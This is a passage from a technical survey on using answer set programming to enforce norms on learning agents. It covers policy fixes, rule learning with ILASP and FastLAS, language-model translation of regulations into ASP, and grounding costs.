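A utility-based policy fix instead maximises the expected reward minus the penalty for violations. Suppose one plan has an expected reward of 100 but could lead to a violation with a penalty of 60, while another has an expected reward of 30 and cannot lead to a violation. The first definition selects the plan that cannot lead to a violation, and the utility-based definition selects the other.

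Finding a policy fix means planning for an environment the agent cannot predict. In general this problem is EXPSPACE-complete, far harder than the NP-complete problems ASP solvers are usually used for. Adam and Eiter therefore use a k-policy fix, a sequence of at most k actions that is optimal for that many steps. The agent takes the first action, or the first few, and the program then computes a new sequence from the new state. With k = 1, this amounts to the normative supervisor.

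The sequence has to be a conformant plan, which is a fixed list of moves that works whatever the environment does. This makes the check cautious. An agent that could step aside when it saw a frog coming might still reject a route because no fixed list of moves avoids the frog in every case. Computing a new plan after each step reduces this problem because the agent can then use the frog's latest position.

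### Checking against every possible behaviour

Adam and Eiter explain their program with Gardener, a game on a grid with walls, stationary plants and frogs that move arbitrarily. The agent has to reach a target cell and kills any plant or frog whose cell it enters.

The program has two parts. The first generates k moves for the agent and computes where they lead. Plants do not move, so this part can already penalise plans that run over them. The second part checks whether the proposed moves also avoid the frogs.

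Suppose, for example, that the agent can go left or right, and a frog can jump to the cell on the left or stay where it is. Going right is always safe. Going left is safe only if the frog stays. A first attempt might be:

```
go_left | go_right.
frog_left | frog_stays.
safe :- go_right.
safe :- go_left, frog_stays.
:- not safe.
```

This program has an answer set in which the agent goes left and the frog stays. The solver chooses the frog's move as well as the agent's, so it can pick one that makes the plan safe. The answer set therefore shows only that going left can be safe, but the agent needs a plan that is safe whatever the frog does.

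The saturation technique corrects this with two more rules:

```
frog_left  :- safe.
frog_stays :- safe.
```

Any candidate set that contains `safe` must now contain both of the frog's moves, even though the frog cannot make both. This makes use of the requirement that an answer set be minimal. In a program with disjunctions, a candidate M is an answer set only if it satisfies the reduct relative to M and no proper subset of M does.

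The constraint requires every answer set to contain `safe`, so the plan to go left has only one candidate, {go_left, frog_left, frog_stays, safe}. The reduct no longer contains the constraint, and the smaller set {go_left, frog_left} satisfies all the other rules. This smaller set, which represents the collision, disqualifies the candidate but cannot be an answer set itself because it does not contain `safe`. The program therefore rejects the plan.

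Any set that contains the plan `go_right` must also contain `safe`, and therefore both of the frog's moves. No smaller set disqualifies the candidate {go_right, frog_left, frog_stays, safe}, so it is an answer set. In general, a plan appears in an answer set only if no behaviour of the frog leads to a violation.

In the full program, the atom `ok(T)` means that the agent has avoided the frog at every step up to T, and the whole plan counts as safe if `ok(k)` holds. Under another rule, a plan also counts as safe if the frog's guessed path leads through a wall. Without this rule, an impossible jump could disqualify a good plan.

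Counting violations is harder, because a saturated answer set contains all the frog's moves at once and no longer represents any particular course of events. Adam and Eiter let the solver mark individual steps as bad and minimise the number of marks:

```
good(T) | bad(T) :- T = 1..k.
ok(T) :- bad(T).
```

As printed, these rules let the solver mark too few steps as bad, which makes the total penalty too low. Marking step k as bad yields `ok(k)`, which is all the check requires, so the solver needs no marks for collisions at earlier steps. Changing the last line to `ok(T) :- bad(T), ok(T-1).` would require a mark for each step at which a collision is possible.

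### Plants, frogs and ghosts

Adam and Eiter used utility-based fixes in all their experiments so that the agent would not get stuck when no strict fix existed. They varied the horizon k and the radius r of a window around the agent. The program excludes everything outside this window, which keeps the program's size manageable.

The grids generated for Gardener measured up to 100 by 100 cells, with walls in a quarter of the cells. The table gives averages for the largest grids, first with 1,000 plants and no frogs, then with 250 plants and 250 frogs. The agent computed a new plan after every step.

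| k | r | Plants killed, no frogs | Time per step | Plants / frogs killed | Time per step | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | – | 11.2 | 0 s | 4.00 / 2.80 | 0.05 s | 0.05 s |
| 1 | 3 | 6.0 | 0.18 s | 2.02 / 1.24 | 0.28 s | 0.4 s |
| 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.20 s | 0.96 / 0.78 | 0.47 s | 1.4 s |
| 6 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.28 s | 0.86 / 0.64 | 1.44 s | 3.5 s |
| 4 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.28 s | 0.90 / 0.76 | 1.42 s | 12.6 s |
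| 6 | 5 | 2.7 | 0.41 s | 1.02 / 0.66 | 6.53 s | 54.8 s |

The start-up times are for the grids with frogs. Looking one step ahead roughly halved the number of plants and frogs killed, and looking four steps ahead reduced it considerably further. Without frogs, the longest horizon and the wider window gave the best result and took under half a second per step. With frogs, the same setting took 6.5 seconds per step and nearly a minute to start, and the agent killed slightly more than it did with the narrower window.

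Carrying out two steps of each plan before computing a new one halved the average time per step, usually with little effect on the number killed. With frogs, k = 6 and r = 3, the time fell from 1.44 to 0.73 seconds per step, and the total killed was 1.46 compared with 1.50.

The remaining figures are hard to judge. Some of these deaths may have been unavoidable, because walls and plants can block every route to the target, but Adam and Eiter do not give the lowest possible number of deaths. The table also omits how often the agent reached the target and how long it took.

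They ran each Pac-Man maze 1,000 times for every setting. The learned policy in the table could see when ghosts were scared and had learned to hunt them. In this study, a vegetarian Pac-Man may eat the blue ghost and no other, the reverse of the rule in Hatschka's experiment, so the two sets of vegetarian results cannot be combined. The table counts only forbidden ghosts:

| Maze and norms | Setting | Forbidden ghosts eaten | Games won | Average score |
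|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ghosts, vegan | learned policy alone | 1.65 | 92% | 1,559 |
| | k = 1, r = 3 | 0.05 | 91% | 1,204 |
| | k = 6, r = 5 | 0.02 | 95% | 1,257 |
| Two ghosts, vegetarian | learned policy alone | 0.82 | 92% | 1,559 |
| | k = 1, r = 3 | 0.00 | 90% | 1,343 |
| | k = 6, r = 5 | 0.00 | 90% | 1,340 |
| Four ghosts, vegan | learned policy alone | 2.28 | 81% | 2,581 |
| | k = 1, r = 3 | 0.07 | 76% | 2,014 |
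| | k = 6, r = 5 | 0.03 | 88% | 2,212 |
| Four ghosts, vegetarian | learned policy alone | 1.68 | 81% | 2,581 |
| | k = 1, r = 3 | 0.03 | 78% | 2,139 |
| | k = 6, r = 5 | 0.02 | 83% | 2,243 |

In Pac-Man, looking one step ahead was almost enough to enforce the norms, since he can only eat a ghost that is very close. Looking further ahead mainly helped him win. In the maze with four ghosts, the vegan Pac-Man won fewer games than the unsupervised one when the program looked one step ahead, but more when it looked six steps ahead. One possible reason is that a Pac-Man who avoids scared ghosts is also further away when they recover.

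The scores are lower mostly because of the norm. Each ghost is worth 200 points, so eating about 2.25 fewer ghosts per game lowers the score by 450 points, more than the whole drop from 2,581 to 2,212. Computing a fix took at most 54 milliseconds on average. A second learned policy, whose input did not show whether ghosts were scared, already ate them rarely, so the fixes had little to improve.

### A router with two norms

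The third experiment shows that the method also works outside grid games. In a content-centric network, computers request data by name instead of by location, and routers along the way keep copies of popular items. Adam and Eiter simulated such a network for 30 seconds in each of five scenarios and watched one busy router with room for 18 items. Under the two norms, the router must not keep news, which has low priority, for more than 10 time steps, or delete government content, which has high priority, within its first 20 time steps.

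The corrected policy was a standard hand-written rule that deletes the least recently used item, so this experiment does not test fixes for a learned policy.

With k = 3, violations over the five scenarios fell from 5,290 to 370 for the news norm and from 287 to 88 for the government norm. All 88 government violations occurred in one scenario, in which so many government items arrived that the router had to delete some early. The total number of requests the router could answer from its own copies fell from 25 to 24. These numbers are too small to show much about the effect on performance. Adam and Eiter give no running times for this experiment and leave a closer study to future work.

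### What a policy fix guarantees

If the solver finds a strict k-policy fix and the program describes the environment correctly, the agent cannot violate the norm in the next k steps, as long as it follows the plan. This guarantee covers every behaviour of the environment that the program allows, however unlikely.

The plan ends after k steps. At that point the agent may be in a dead end, with a frog closing in and no strict fix available. Computing a new plan after every step makes this less likely but cannot rule it out, because each plan covers only the next k steps.

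The window can shorten the guarantee further. The agent and a frog can each move one cell per step, so a frog just outside a window of radius 3 can reach the agent after two steps. With k = 6 and r = 3, the program therefore plans six steps ahead, but only the first step is guaranteed to be safe from frogs outside the window. Increasing r to 5 extends this guarantee to the first two steps.

The utility-based fixes in the experiments do not guarantee even this much, because they can accept a violation if the expected reward is high enough. In Gardener, the penalty for killing a plant or a frog was higher than the reward for any single action, but the rewards for several actions plus the bonus for reaching the target can exceed it. Hard constraints, as in Tummala and Inclezan's traffic program, could rule out the most serious violations, as long as the agent has a fallback when no plan satisfies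 them.

### When the model is wrong

The guarantee also depends on the description of the environment. *Deontic Challenges Combined with ASP-Planning on RL-Training for the FrozenLake and Extensions* (Schmitt, 2025) shows how much can go wrong when that description is incomplete. In FrozenLake, an agent crosses a grid of ice to reach a goal without falling into a hole. In Schmitt's version, the agent slides sideways in 20 per cent of its moves, and a second figure, the traverser, crosses the lake on a fixed path. Some tiles are cracked and break if both figures stand on them.

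The planner is an answer set program written for telingo. It ranks plans higher if they break fewer or less important norms. These norms include staying on tiles with no hole next to them, returning to such a tile after leaving one, and keeping off the traverser's tile. Schmitt deliberately had the planner assume that every move succeeds and that the traverser never moves.

Even this planner was useful during training. On one level with 28 tiles, agents that could use it during training reached the goal in about half of test runs, compared with 17 or 18 per cent in most settings for agents that trained without it. Learning from experience can correct a planner's mistakes, and good suggestions help the agent avoid a long search for the only reward, which is at the goal.

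Schmitt then used the same planner to correct policies after training. When the next few steps of the learned policy seemed to break a norm, the planner replaced the agent's action with its own. This made nearly all the policies worse:

| Level | Goal reached, before → after fixing | Violations per run, before → after fixing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 tiles | 62% → 67% | standing on the traverser's tile: 0.22 → 0.87 |
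| 7 × 4 tiles | 52% → 9% | not returning to a safe tile: 1.73 → 0.30 |
| 8 × 8 tiles | 54% → 24% | not returning to a safe tile: 0.11 → 0.24 |

On the small level, the agent reached the goal more often but also stood on the traverser's tile about four times as often. On the middle level, it broke the duty to return less often but hardly ever reached the goal. The drop in violations there may not be an improvement, because an agent whose run ends early has less time to commit them.

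Schmitt identifies two causes. First, the planner could not predict the traverser's movements, so it sent the agent into the traverser's path. Second, with many norms in force, nearly every plan broke at least one, so the planner overrode what the agent had learned at almost every step. Schmitt suggests letting only the most important norms trigger a correction, while still considering all the norms in the new plan.

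These results do not show that Adam and Eiter's method fails, because their program checks a plan against every move a frog could make, while Schmitt's planner relies on a single prediction that is often wrong. But in Adam and Eiter's games, the programmer knew exactly what the frogs and ghosts could do. A designer who has to describe pedestrians or other drivers can make the same kind of mistake as Schmitt's planner by leaving out something they might do. Allowing for every conceivable movement would avoid this, but might leave the agent with no acceptable plan.

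Schmitt also tested a filter that avoids the planner's errors by checking only the next step, without using the planner. On the 8 × 8 level, the filter cut failures to return to a safe tile from 0.11 to 0.05 per run and hardly affected success. But on the 7 × 4 level, it made the agent so cautious that it reached the goal in 11 per cent of runs instead of 51.

### Teaching the norms instead

The alternative is to include the norms in training from the start, as Neufeld did. Alcaraz develops this approach further in π-NoCCHIO, which uses formal argumentation instead of ASP. During training, the system simulates arguments between the parties concerned, such as a taxi company and the police, about whether a norm applies. For example, the taxi company might claim an exception to the ban on stopping in the road, and the police might reject it because there is a parking space nearby. If the norm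 applies and the agent has broken it, the agent receives a violation signal. The agent learns separate Q-values for rewards and violations, so it can account for later violations without a planner or a fixed horizon.

An agent driving a simulated taxi learned to earn the highest possible reward without breaking a norm. Part of its strategy was to wait until evening, when it was allowed to drive fast, before setting off to collect its passenger. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and treats it as a separate problem. A norm filter would not have prevented it, because waiting broke no norm.

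An operator can switch individual norms on or off after training, but only those the agent has trained with. Alcaraz notes that the agent would not know how to respond to a new norm. The agent has to train again to learn it, and Adam and Eiter propose their policy fixes for use in the meantime.

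## Learning the rules from examples and translating them from text

Adam and Eiter's program can enforce a new norm without retraining the agent, but someone first has to write the norm as ASP rules. Software can do part of that work. A rule learner searches for rules that reproduce people's verdicts on example situations. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can translate a written regulation into an ASP program.

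### Learning from answer sets

Inductive logic programming is the branch of machine learning that produces logic programs. Most of its early systems learned Prolog. Law, Russo and Broda (2020), in *The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs*, describe one that learns answer set programs. The user gives ILASP three inputs:

- The background knowledge B is an ASP program containing what is already known, such as a map of the hospital.
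- The hypothesis space is the set of rules that the learner may use. The user doesn't list these rules, but declares which predicates may appear in heads and which in bodies.
- Each example names atoms that an answer set must contain (the inclusions) and atoms that it must not contain (the exclusions). It can also have a context C, which is a set of facts that hold only in that example.

A hypothesis H is any selection of rules from the hypothesis space. It solves the task if it meets two conditions:

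- For every positive example, B ∪ H ∪ C has at least one answer set with all the inclusions and none of the exclusions.
- For every negative example, B ∪ H ∪ C has no such answer set.

If several hypotheses qualify, ILASP returns one of the shortest, measured by the number of atoms in its rules.

Law and colleagues illustrate this with three coins. They give ILASP two throws as positive examples, and the first coin lands on heads in both. ILASP returns two rules under which every coin shows heads unless it shows tails, and tails unless it shows heads. This is the even loop that also represents two conflicting norms. A single throw would not have been enough to learn these rules, because three facts listing its results are shorter. To record that the first coin can never land on tails, Law and colleagues add a negative example with that outcome, and ILASP adds the fact that this coin shows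 heads.

### A ban and its exception

Suppose a head nurse judges a few situations in which the hospital robot might enter a ward. The first two lines below are verdicts, and the others declare the hypothesis space:

```
#pos({forbidden}, {}, {quiet_hours.}).
#pos({}, {forbidden}, {}).
#modeh(forbidden).
#modeb(quiet_hours).
#modeb(emergency).
```

In one example, entry is forbidden during quiet hours, and in another it is not forbidden on an ordinary afternoon, outside quiet hours and with no emergency. The shortest rule that fits both examples is `forbidden :- quiet_hours.` An unconditional ban is shorter but wrongly forbids entry in the afternoon, as does `forbidden :- not emergency.`, because there is no emergency then.

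The nurse now adds a third verdict, that the robot may enter during quiet hours if there is an emergency:

```
#pos({}, {forbidden}, {quiet_hours. emergency.}).
```

With this one example added, the simple ban no longer fits the examples. The shortest rule that fits them is `forbidden :- quiet_hours, not emergency.`, which is a defeasible norm.

The nurse never judged an emergency outside quiet hours. The learned rule allows entry in that case only because ILASP prefers short programs, though this is probably the right result. A more serious problem arises if the designer also declares a predicate `alarm` and an alarm sounds in the nurse's emergency example. The condition `not alarm` then fits as well as `not emergency`, and ILASP may return either. The wrong choice would let the robot enter sleeping patients' rooms during fire drills. To rule this out, the nurse has to judge a situation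 with an alarm but no emergency.

### Preferences and doubtful examples

A learner cannot infer weak constraints from positive and negative examples, because a weak constraint ranks answer sets without removing any. In *Learning Weak Constraints in Answer Set Programming* (2015), Law, Russo and Broda therefore introduced ordering examples, which state that one partial answer set is better than another. A brave ordering must hold for at least one pair of answer sets that match the two partial ones, and a cautious ordering must hold for every such pair. They tried the method on interview-scheduling preferences.

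The 2020 paper uses journeys with several legs. A traveller prefers walking 500 metres through a fairly safe area and then taking a bus to a journey that ends with a kilometre on foot through a dangerous one. The same traveller is indifferent between two journeys made entirely by bus, although their crime ratings differ. From several such comparisons ILASP learns three weak constraints:

```
:~ leg_mode(L,walk), leg_crime_rating(L,C), C > 3. [1@3,L,C]
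:~ leg_mode(L,bus). [1@2,L]
:~ leg_mode(L,walk), leg_distance(L,D). [D@1,L,D]
```

Avoiding walks through dangerous areas comes first, then taking few buses, then walking a short distance. The learner found these priority levels itself, whereas Hatschka had to derive them from a ranking of norms. People find it easier to say which of two courses of action is better than to say how much a norm weighs. But choices reveal what people prefer, so a learner that watched ordinary drivers would also learn their preference for speeding. If the weak constraints are to represent norms, the comparisons should come from someone who is judging conduct.

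Some verdicts will be wrong. ILASP lets the user give each example a penalty for leaving it uncovered, and then minimises

```
length of H + penalties of all uncovered examples
```

ILASP must cover any example without a stated penalty. Suppose the nurse's first two verdicts have no stated penalty and the emergency has a penalty of 1. The simple ban has two atoms and leaves one example uncovered, for a total of 3. The ban with its exception has three atoms and covers every example, also for a total of 3, so ILASP may drop the exception. If all three verdicts have a penalty of 1, the best hypothesis is the empty one, which has a total of 1 and contains no ban.

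Exceptions are especially vulnerable to this because the data contain few examples of the rare situations that call for them. A designer should make the examples that concern people's safety compulsory. Compulsory examples also help to reveal a missing concept. If the designer had forgotten to declare `emergency`, no hypothesis could separate the nurse's first verdict from her third. A learner with compulsory examples would then report that there is no solution, whereas with low penalties it would treat one of her verdicts as a mistake.

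### Revising norms from use cases

Rulebooks usually exist already and need correcting. In *Normative Design using Inductive Learning*, Corapi, Russo and colleagues (2011) start from an institution written in the format that Cliffe and colleagues had translated into ASP. The designer writes use cases, each pairing a sequence of events with the outcome the norms should produce. If the solver finds that the current norms do not produce that outcome, a learner proposes a revision.

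The designer first marks which rules may change. The learner can delete a rule, add a fact, or add or delete a condition, and it looks for the fewest changes that make the expected outcome true in every answer set. To express this search as a standard learning task, the program attaches a switch to each condition and adds the condition `not exception(...)` to each rule. The learner then deletes a condition by learning that its switch is off, and adds one by learning a rule for `exception`.

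Their case study concerns file sharing. Each agent holds some blocks of a file, and after downloading a block it must share one before it downloads another. VIP agents are exempt. An agent that breaks the rule commits misuse and loses the power to download. The designer's draft has three flaws: it omits the VIP exemption, it never defines misuse, and it contains a typing error. In simplified form, the faulty rule is:

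```
downloads(X,B) :- transfer(Y,Y,B), has(Y,B).
```

The first `Y` in `transfer` should be `X`, for the agent that receives the block. The use case lists six downloads by three agents. Only the last download, by Alice, is a violation.

The first proposal correctly adds the VIP exemption. But it repairs the typing error by deleting the condition with `transfer`, so every agent counts as downloading any block that somebody holds. This satisfies the use case, which listed only particular violations that must not occur. The designer finds unwanted violations at every time point in the answer set and tightens the use case to rule out any violation or misuse except Alice's at the end. In the next round, the learner restores the condition with the right variable, keeps the exemption, and adds a rule that defines misuse. Computing this revision took 23 seconds on a desktop computer of the time.

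The preference for minimal change had favoured the faulty repair because it was the smaller one. Corapi and colleagues prove that revision converges on the intended norms in what they call an ideal case, where the designer supplies every possible use case. In practice the designer has to read the proposals, and the designer in this example noticed the error only by looking beyond the stated use case. Corapi and colleagues studied one small institution with seven rules, and they did not test whether designers find errors faster with the tool than without it.

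### How the hypothesis space grows

In the ward example, each of the two conditions can appear in a rule, appear under `not`, or be absent. That gives 3² = 9 possible rules and 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of those rules. With 20 conditions there are about 3.5 billion possible rules, even without variables.

ILASP handles large rule spaces badly because it writes out every rule in them. *Inducing game rules from varying quality game play* (2020) describes how the system generates all rules up to a certain length, gives each one an atom that makes it active or inactive, and uses clingo to find which should be active. Later versions cope with more examples and more noise, but according to Law and colleagues, none of the versions up to 2020 scales to large rule spaces. The designer therefore has to keep the space small by guessing which conditions will matter.

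FastLAS, which Law, Russo and colleagues (2020), in *FastLAS*, introduced, builds only the rules that the examples call for. For the nurse's three verdicts it would proceed like this:

1. For each atom that an example requires, it writes the longest rule that derives the atom there. Only the first verdict requires `forbidden`, and the longest rule is `forbidden :- quiet_hours, not emergency.`
2. It looks for shorter rules that cover several examples at once. With a single rule there are none.
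3. It drops conditions where this improves the score and contradicts no compulsory example. Without `quiet_hours` the rule would forbid entry in the afternoon, and without `not emergency` it would forbid entry in the emergency, so both stay.
4. It selects the best combination from the rules that remain, here one rule instead of nine.

Law and colleagues prove that the reduced set always contains an optimal solution if the task has one. On a task of splitting sentences into phrases, with 500 examples, FastLAS took 4.5 seconds and ILASP3 took 1,051 seconds, with nearly the same accuracy. On a task of recognising from video data when two people meet, FastLAS searched a space of more than 2⁴⁴ rules in half the time ILASP3 needed to search a space of 3,370. FastLAS also found better rules that were outside ILASP3's smaller space.

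FastLAS gives up generality for this speed. Its first version learns only programs with exactly one answer set for each example, and no choice rules or weak constraints. It therefore cannot learn the even loop that represents an unresolved conflict, or the traveller's preferences. A learned predicate also cannot appear in the body of another rule, so the system cannot learn a ban together with the contrary-to-duty obligation to report its violation if the rule for the obligation mentions the ban. The second release lifts some of these restrictions, according to SPIKE Imperial's *FastLAS* page.

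### Permissions learned from access logs

FastLAS also lets the designer replace program length with another scoring function. The reason is a safety problem with short rules. Drozdov, Law and colleagues, in *Online Symbolic Learning of Policies for Explainable Security*, give an example in which a network has allowed two requests from one computer to a certain server and denied one from another computer. The shortest rule that fits allows everything from the first computer, to any server and by any method. The most specific rules allow only exact repetitions of the two requests. A useful policy lies in between, and Drozdov and colleagues score each rule r accordingly:

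```
score(r) = (length(r) - ideal)^(2k) + c
```

The designer influences the ideal number of conditions, and k determines how steeply the score rises as the number moves away from that ideal. Each rule also adds a constant c to the score, which discourages long lists of rules. FastLAS then minimises the total.

Short rules cover too much. The preference for short programs is therefore risky when the system learns permissions but fairly safe when it learns prohibitions, because an overly broad prohibition errs on the side of refusal. However, a system that learns only prohibitions has to allow whatever they don't cover, including requests nobody has seen before.

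Law and colleagues tested FastLAS on two sets of access data, one from Amazon and one for a project management system. In the table, recall is the share of rightly granted requests that the learned policy also grants, and precision is the share of the policy's grants that are correct. The permissive scoring function favours policies with many rules over those with few.

| Data | Scoring function | Recall | Precision |
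|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | shortest program | 0.782 | 0.957 |
| Amazon | permissive | 0.820 | 0.955 |
| Project management | shortest program | 0.905 | 0.951 |
| Project management | permissive | 0.991 | 0.917 |

In the last row, hardly any legitimate requests are refused, but about one in twelve of the requests granted should have been refused. A hospital might accept that error rate for patient records in an emergency, but a bank probably would not.

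Even these figures overstate how good the policies are. A log contains only requests that somebody made, so it has no entry for the thousands of employees who never asked for a resource and perhaps should not have it. A stricter measure, universal F1, counts an error for each of these employees the policy would admit. On four Amazon resources, programs learned with the ordinary scoring functions scored between 0.01 and 0.04 on a scale up to 1. Programs learned with a scoring function designed for this measure scored 0.05 to 0.11, about the same as the best earlier methods. The measure is too harsh, since some of those employees would have been entitled to access, but the low scores are a warning that a policy can agree with its log almost everywhere and still grant far too much access outside it.

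Drozdov and colleagues add a human check. Their system compares incoming requests with those it learned from and learns a new policy when the difference becomes unusual. It then shows the changes to a user, who approves or rejects them. This review is practical because the policy consists of readable rules.

Published work on physical agents is at an earlier stage. *A Generative Policy Model for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* describes vehicles that learn high-level policies from knowledge that other vehicles share. It uses answer set grammars, which are grammars with ASP conditions attached, and its data include the driving task, the weather and the visibility. *Using an ASG based Generative Policy to Model Human Rules* applies the technique to military resupply missions and recovers rules from example decisions. People had written those rules beforehand to generate the examples, so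 the result shows that a learner can recover an existing rulebook, but not whether it could extract one from the less orderly judgments of real commanders.

### Programs that run and programs that are right

Many norms are already written down, and a language model can translate a page of them into ASP within seconds. The solver rejects the program if its syntax is wrong, but a program that runs may still mean something different from the original text.

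The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in the neighbouring field of planning, language models wrote syntactically correct descriptions in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, more than 96 per cent of the time. On the same kind of task, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of the descriptions had the intended meaning.

Language models' results at writing ASP programs have changed quickly. *ASP-Bench* (Szeider, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which ChatGPT-3.5 wrote flawed programs for 17 of 21 graph problems in a single attempt. The best published accuracy on an older set of 200 problems was 58.5 per cent, but the scoring compared the text of the programs, so many correct ones also failed. Szeider built a new set of 128 problems, including scheduling, logic puzzles and planning. A separate script for each problem checks whether the solution satisfies it, however the program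 is written.

He gave the problems to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from September 2025. The agent could run clingo, read the error messages, test single rules and try again, but had no access to the checking scripts. It attempted each easy problem twice and each hard one three times, and succeeded every time. The hard problems took 7.7 code executions on average. In one run of a hard problem based on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs, the agent wrote a correct model almost at once and needed six executions. In another run its first model was too slow, so it tested the rules with one to three disks before returning to four disks, and needed twenty executions.

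This is strong evidence that current language models can write working ASP when they can test it, but weaker evidence about norms. The problem descriptions are precise, unlike many regulations. Sonnet 4.5 also helped to write the problems, which may have made them easier for it to understand. Finally, the scripts check a solution to only one instance, so a program can pass even if its general rules are wrong for other instances, and a safety rule has to be right in untested situations too.

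### How translations of norms go wrong

Studies of legal texts mostly use languages other than ASP, but the errors they describe would also occur in translations into ASP. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) examines translations of statutes into a Prolog-based language for legal rules. The models did not reliably distinguish a general rule from its subrules. They also overgeneralised, oversimplified and drew inferences that the text does not support. Any of these three errors can change the scope of a norm.

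*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a subtler fault. Legal texts contain constitutive norms, which define terms such as "adult" or "employee", alongside the rules that use those terms. GPT-4 wrote a classification directly into a rule instead of defining it separately. Such a program can return correct answers until the legislature changes the definition, and then someone has to find every rule that contains the old one.

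Some methods include a step that can introduce unsupported inferences. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) has a language model translate traffic rules into Prolog by identifying who does what, adding implicit facts about the scene, mapping the result to predicates and writing the code. Adding these facts is often necessary because drafters leave out what every driver knows. But a fact that the model adds looks the same in the program as one from the highway code, unless its origin is labelled.

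Negation deserves particular care in ASP. *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?* (2025), which turns ASP programs into English for a benchmark, instructs the translator to render default negation as a lack of evidence and strong negation as explicit falsehood. Regulations rarely make that distinction. Take the sentence "During quiet hours the robot must not enter the ward unless there is an emergency." A language model could plausibly produce any of these:

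```
:- enter, quiet_hours, not emergency.
forbidden :- quiet_hours, not emergency.
forbidden :- quiet_hours, -emergency.
```

All three rules run. The hard constraint makes it impossible to represent a violation. Of the other two, only the middle rule forbids entry when the robot has no information about emergencies. Test cases that specify whether there is an emergency will never distinguish these two rules.

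### What solver feedback can repair

*Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* (2026) uses a repair loop with two kinds of prompt. If the rules have a syntax error, the language model receives the solver's error message and has to correct them. If they run but give the wrong answer, it receives that answer and the correct one. *A Solver-in-the-Loop Framework for Improving LLMs on Answer Set Programming* (2025) uses the solver to select training data. It samples partial programs for logic puzzles, keeps those that run and still allow the known solution, and trains language models on them. The training improved open models of various sizes, especially on the more complex puzzles.

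The solver can detect syntax errors on its own, but it needs a known answer to detect errors of meaning. Puzzles come with known answers, but for a new regulation somebody has to supply them, and *Toward Safe LLM Agents* identifies the lack of such answers in new domains as an open problem. Without them, a repair loop can make the program worse. If two norms contradict each other and the program has no answer set, a model told to make the program run may delete one of the norms.

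Corapi's use cases would fill part of this gap. The people responsible for the norms would judge a set of situations before they see any program, and the solver would compare the translation with their verdicts. If the translation disagrees with a verdict, a rule learner can propose the smallest change, or the language model can translate the text again. Passing the test shows only that the translation agrees with the examples, which is also all that is guaranteed for a learned rule. A translation has the advantage that a reviewer can also check each rule against a sentence of the source.

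The solver can help to choose the situations. Suppose two language models translate the sentence about quiet hours independently, and their programs derive `forbidden1` and `forbidden2`. This program searches for cases in which they disagree:

```
{quiet_hours; emergency; -emergency}.
forbidden1 :- quiet_hours, not emergency.
forbidden2 :- quiet_hours, -emergency.
differ :- forbidden1, not forbidden2.
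differ :- forbidden2, not forbidden1.
:- not differ.
```

The program has a single answer set, in which quiet hours are in force and nobody knows whether there is an emergency. A hospital manager can decide that case without reading any ASP. If the program had no answer set, the two translations would agree in every situation that these conditions can describe. They could still both be wrong, particularly if the two models were trained on similar texts and mistranslated the sentence in the same way.

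## How program size and planning horizon limit speed

A solver can compare two translations of the quiet-hours rule almost at once because that program has three conditions and no variables. A robot that applies the rule while moving through a building also needs rules about places, objects and time steps, which can make its program too large or too hard to solve in time. Grounding the program, searching for an answer set, allowing for everything the environment might do, and proving that no better answer set exists all take time, and speeding up one of these often slows down another.

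### How one rule becomes 100 million

In the Gardener game, where an agent must not run over frogs, Adam and Eiter check each plan with a rule like this:

```
ok(T) :- player(T,C,R), frog(T,C2,R2), C != C2, ok(T-1).
```

Under one rule, the agent has avoided the frog up to step T if it had avoided it up to the previous step and the two are in different columns at step T. Another rule does the same for rows. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells, the agent and the frog can each be in 10,000 places, so the column rule has 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million copies for every time step, or 600 million for a horizon of six.

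The rows `R` and `R2` play no part in the comparison. If the programmer splits each position into a column atom and a row atom, the rule needs only the columns:

```
ok(T) :- player_col(T,C), frog_col(T,C2), C != C2, ok(T-1).
```

Now there are 100 × 100 = 10,000 copies per step. A window around the agent reduces the number further. A window of radius 3 has 7 × 7 cells, and one of radius 5 has 11 × 11.

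| Area in the program | Joint coordinates, one step | Columns alone, one step | Joint coordinates, six steps | Columns alone, six steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole grid | 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 600,000,000 | 60,000 |
| Radius 5 | 14,641 | 121 | 87,846 | 726 |
| Radius 3 | 2,401 | 49 | 14,406 | 294 |

(The true numbers are slightly lower, because the grounder discards the copies in which the columns are equal.)

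Splitting works only for properties that the program can treat independently. With two frogs, each atom must also name its frog. Otherwise, the program could combine one frog's column with the other's row and detect a collision where there is no frog. The window has a greater drawback, because the agent plans as if nothing existed outside it.

### Grounding once or grounding every time

A grounder normally writes out only some of the combinations. *EZSMT Version 3, Matured* (2026) describes "intelligent grounding", in which the grounder simplifies the program as it goes without changing its answer sets. It starts from the facts and keeps a list of atoms that could turn out to be true. If the program states where the player and the frog start, each can be in at most 49 cells after six moves. The rule with joint coordinates then has at most 2,401 copies at step 6 and 4,675 over all six steps,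 even on the large grid.

Adam and Eiter's count is so much higher because they ground the program only once. Clingo's multi-shot solving lets the programmer declare some atoms as inputs, whose truth values other software sets before each run. The agent can then move, update the inputs and solve again without regrounding. But the grounder has to generate rules for every position the inputs could describe, and it cannot simplify a rule whose conditions depend on inputs that have not been set. This explains the long start-up times in Gardener.

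The choice between the two depends on how much changes from one decision to the next. Grounding once helps an agent that decides many times a minute in the same kind of surroundings, but not a robot that makes one long plan each morning.

*On the Foundations of Grounding in Answer Set Programming* (2021) notes that the complete set of copies is often infinite, so the grounder has to find a finite set with the same meaning, if one exists. The order of the rules can change the ground program the grounder produces, but not its answer sets.

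### Counting variables in a norm

In the worst case, a rule with v variables has nᵛ copies for n constants. The wording of a norm therefore affects its cost. Suppose a hospital with 100 rooms forbids any chain of three open doors:

```
:- open(A,B), open(B,C), open(C,D).
```

Four variables give up to 100 million copies. The programmer can cut the rule into pieces with two variables each:

```
one(C) :- open(C,D).
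two(B) :- open(B,C), one(C).
:- open(A,B), two(B).
```

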